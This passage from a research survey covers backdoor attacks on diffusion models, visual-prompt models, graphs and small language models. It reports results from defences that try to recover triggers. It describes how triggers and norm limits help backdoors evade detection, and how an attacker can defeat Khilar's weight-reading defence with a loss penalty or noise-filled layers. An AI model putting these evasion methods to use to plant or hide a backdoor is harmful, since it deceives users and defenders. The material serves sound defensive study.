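Truong and Le used CIFAR-10 to compare their attack with two earlier ones. VillanDiffusion uses a picture of a stop sign as its trigger, and UIBDiffusion uses a faint pattern optimised on an image classifier.

| Poisoning rate | VillanDiffusion | UIBDiffusion | TooBad |
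|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 5% | 38% | 16% | 98% |
| 10% | 96% | 74% | 99% |

Computing TooBad's trigger took about five minutes, while 50 passes of poisoned training took about two hours. At a 5% poisoning rate, the attack needed only three to five passes to reach nearly 100% success. UIBDiffusion's poor results suggest that a pattern optimised to fool a classifier does little against a generator. The comparison with VillanDiffusion is less direct, because TooBad also changes how the attacker adds the trigger to the training images. TooBad was less effective on another type of generator, called a noise conditional score network, where it succeeded 69% of the time even with 25% of the data poisoned.

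Three defences tried to reconstruct the trigger from the model and then decide whether the model had a backdoor. Truong and Le also removed each limit in turn. The table shows the share of backdoored cases that each defence detected.

| Defence | Both limits | Only the L∞ limit | Only the L0 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elijah | 0% | 3.3% | 10.2% |
| TERD | 0% | 12.0% | 76.7% |
| PureDiffusion | 0% | 14.1% | 100% |

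Limiting the largest change was the most effective way to prevent detection. The rest of the attack stayed the same, so this is some of the clearest evidence that a norm limit itself helps a backdoor evade trigger inversion.

### Visual prompts and graphs

Users can adapt a large image model to a new task without changing its weights by learning a visual prompt, such as a border of pixels around every image. *BADBONE* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who publishes the large model and leaves users to learn their own prompts. The trigger is a fixed white square, so the attack does not use a norm limit or a chosen neuron.

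The problem is still bilevel, but the victim now trains a prompt instead of the model's weights. The attacker learns a prompt as the victim would, then holds it fixed while training the model to respond to the trigger. The attacker repeats these steps, starting each round with a new prompt, which should keep the backdoor from depending on any particular one. The attack had a 98.7% success rate on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet50 model.

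The backdoor is meant to work only when the input has both a prompt and the trigger, so a defender who tests the published model without a prompt may see nothing unusual. Yang and colleagues found that six defences, including Neural Cleanse and channel-Lipschitz pruning, were largely ineffective. However, the trigger is a white square that is easy to see in the image.

Graph data consist of nodes and the links between them. A link is either present or absent, so an attacker cannot change it by a small amount, and the closest counterpart of an L0 limit is a cap on the number of nodes or links added. The nested problem stays the same. *HeteroHBA*, the December 2025 graph attack mentioned earlier, approximates it with a surrogate model, as some image attacks do.

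### Language models

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. An attacker can change a pixel slightly, such as from 138 to 139, but can only change a token by replacing it with another one. Suppose the embedding of "the" is (0, 0) and the nearest other embedding is 1 away. Moving the embedding of "the" by 0.2 gives a point that matches no token, and rounding to the nearest token gives "the" again.

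Attackers therefore use other methods to keep a text trigger from being noticed or set off by accident. A model easily learns to associate a rare token with the target behaviour, and the token seldom appears in ordinary text, but a reader may find it odd. A natural phrase looks less suspicious, but other users may type it by chance. An attacker can also replace words with others that have similar embeddings. This method is the closest to a norm limit, but words with opposite meanings can also have similar embeddings, so a reader may notice the change even when the distance is small.

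#### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar showed in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026) that a defender can sometimes read part of a trigger phrase from the suspect model's weights without running the model, even when nobody would guess the phrase.

The study used small language models fine-tuned to name capital cities. The questions often included a suggested answer, and the models learned to answer correctly whether or not the suggestion was right. In the backdoored models, a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" at the start of the question made the model agree with the suggestion. The training data also contained similar phrases, such as "Quartz tally:", paired with correct answers, so a method that only detected unusual openings could pick the wrong phrase.

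The defender has the suspect model, the public model it came from and several clean fine-tuned versions of that public model. For each token, the method takes these steps:

1. Run the public model to find the token's representation *x* at the input of each layer to be examined.
2. Subtract the weights of a clean reference model from those of the suspect to get the difference Δ*W*.
3. Compute ‖Δ*W* *x*‖₂, which measures how much the difference in weights changes the layer's response to that token.
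4. Subtract the average of this value for pairs of clean models, and divide by its standard deviation.

The last step matters because fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly in any model. Suppose "the" scores 20 in the suspect model, and clean models average 19 with a standard deviation of 2. Its adjusted score is 0.5. If "ledger" scores 9, and clean models average 4 with a standard deviation of 1, its adjusted score is 5. Khilar tested three backdoors with and without this adjustment, and the method found a trigger token for all three with it and for none without it.

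The method examines five layers, every second one of the first nine. It takes each token's highest adjusted score and names the top-scoring token that consists of at least three letters. To pass the main test, it had to name a token from the actual trigger phrase. An attacker could try to counter the method by leaving the early layers unchanged, disguising them afterwards or training against the method.

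| What the attacker did | Trigger token found |
|---|---|
| Trained all the layers | 14 of 14 |
| Left the first six layers unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Did the same, then retrained those layers on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Left the first 13 layers unchanged, then filled them with other changes | 0 of 16 |
| Added a penalty on the trace during training | 0 of 8 |

The 14 ordinary backdoors come from only six trigger phrases, each trained two or three times, in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. The method also found the trigger in all six ordinary backdoors in another model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Khilar reports those results separately because that model learned the task poorly.

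The two successful countermeasures need not weaken the backdoor. Filling the unchanged layers with random noise left the backdoor working 100% of the time. An attacker who knows the method can instead add ‖Δ*W* *x*‖₂² for the trigger's tokens to the training loss. This also left the attack success rate at 100%, and left clean accuracy at 88%. The penalty is similar to the limits that other attacks place on changes in feature space, but it limits how strongly the altered weights respond to the trigger.

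In all eight penalised models, a trigger token still had the highest score in at least one part of the network, but another token had a higher score elsewhere. A defender who listed the top-scoring token from each part would have found the trigger among about ten tokens. Khilar did not measure how often this method would raise false alarms on clean models.

The backdoor may not depend on the trace. Restoring all the examined weights to their original values left the attack success rate at 97%. As with the anchor neuron of Li and colleagues, a part of the network that responds to the trigger may not be necessary to the backdoor. A defender can still use the token. In six of the backdoors used to develop the method, deleting the recovered token from the input cut the average attack success rate from 100% to 5% without reducing clean accuracy. In another test on development models, one pass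 of fine-tuning on clean data left the attack success rate at 99%.

The results assume an attacker who installs the backdoor by training on poisoned data, so they do not contradict the proofs of Goldwasser and colleagues, whose attacker constructs the weights directly. Khilar interprets the results as an example of Kaneko's claim that a rule learned from poisoned data can also be recovered, although the defender here, unlike Kaneko's, does not need labelled examples.

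The tests used one artificial task and models with at most about half a billion parameters, far fewer than the leading language models have. The attacker left the embeddings unchanged and put the trigger in 12.5% of the training examples. All the trigger phrases contained distinctive words, such as "Pelican dossier:", and the method works less well on common words. It would miss a trigger made only of digits or very short words.

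### What carries over

Attackers can apply nested optimisation to very different models by updating two things in turn. AIBA, PASTA and INACTIVE alternate between the trigger and the model, while BadBone alternates between the model and an imitation of the victim's prompt. None of these attacks calculates how the trained model would respond to a change in the trigger, so they use the same approximation as most attacks on image classifiers. The studies give little evidence that alternating is necessary. TooBad worked at very low poisoning rates with a trigger computed on a frozen model, and the two transformer papers mainly compare whole attacks.

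A pixel norm does not generalise well as a measure of stealth. On a transformer, it measures how visible the trigger is to a person but not how much the trigger disturbs attention. On a self-supervised encoder, a trigger with a small norm can fail because the encoder has learned to ignore changes of that kind. In a diffusion model's starting noise, norm limits made the trigger harder to reconstruct, which has little to do with what a person can see. These studies offer no equivalent limit for text. Khilar's trigger phrases are visible to anyone who reads the input and stay secret only as long as nobody knows which words to look for.
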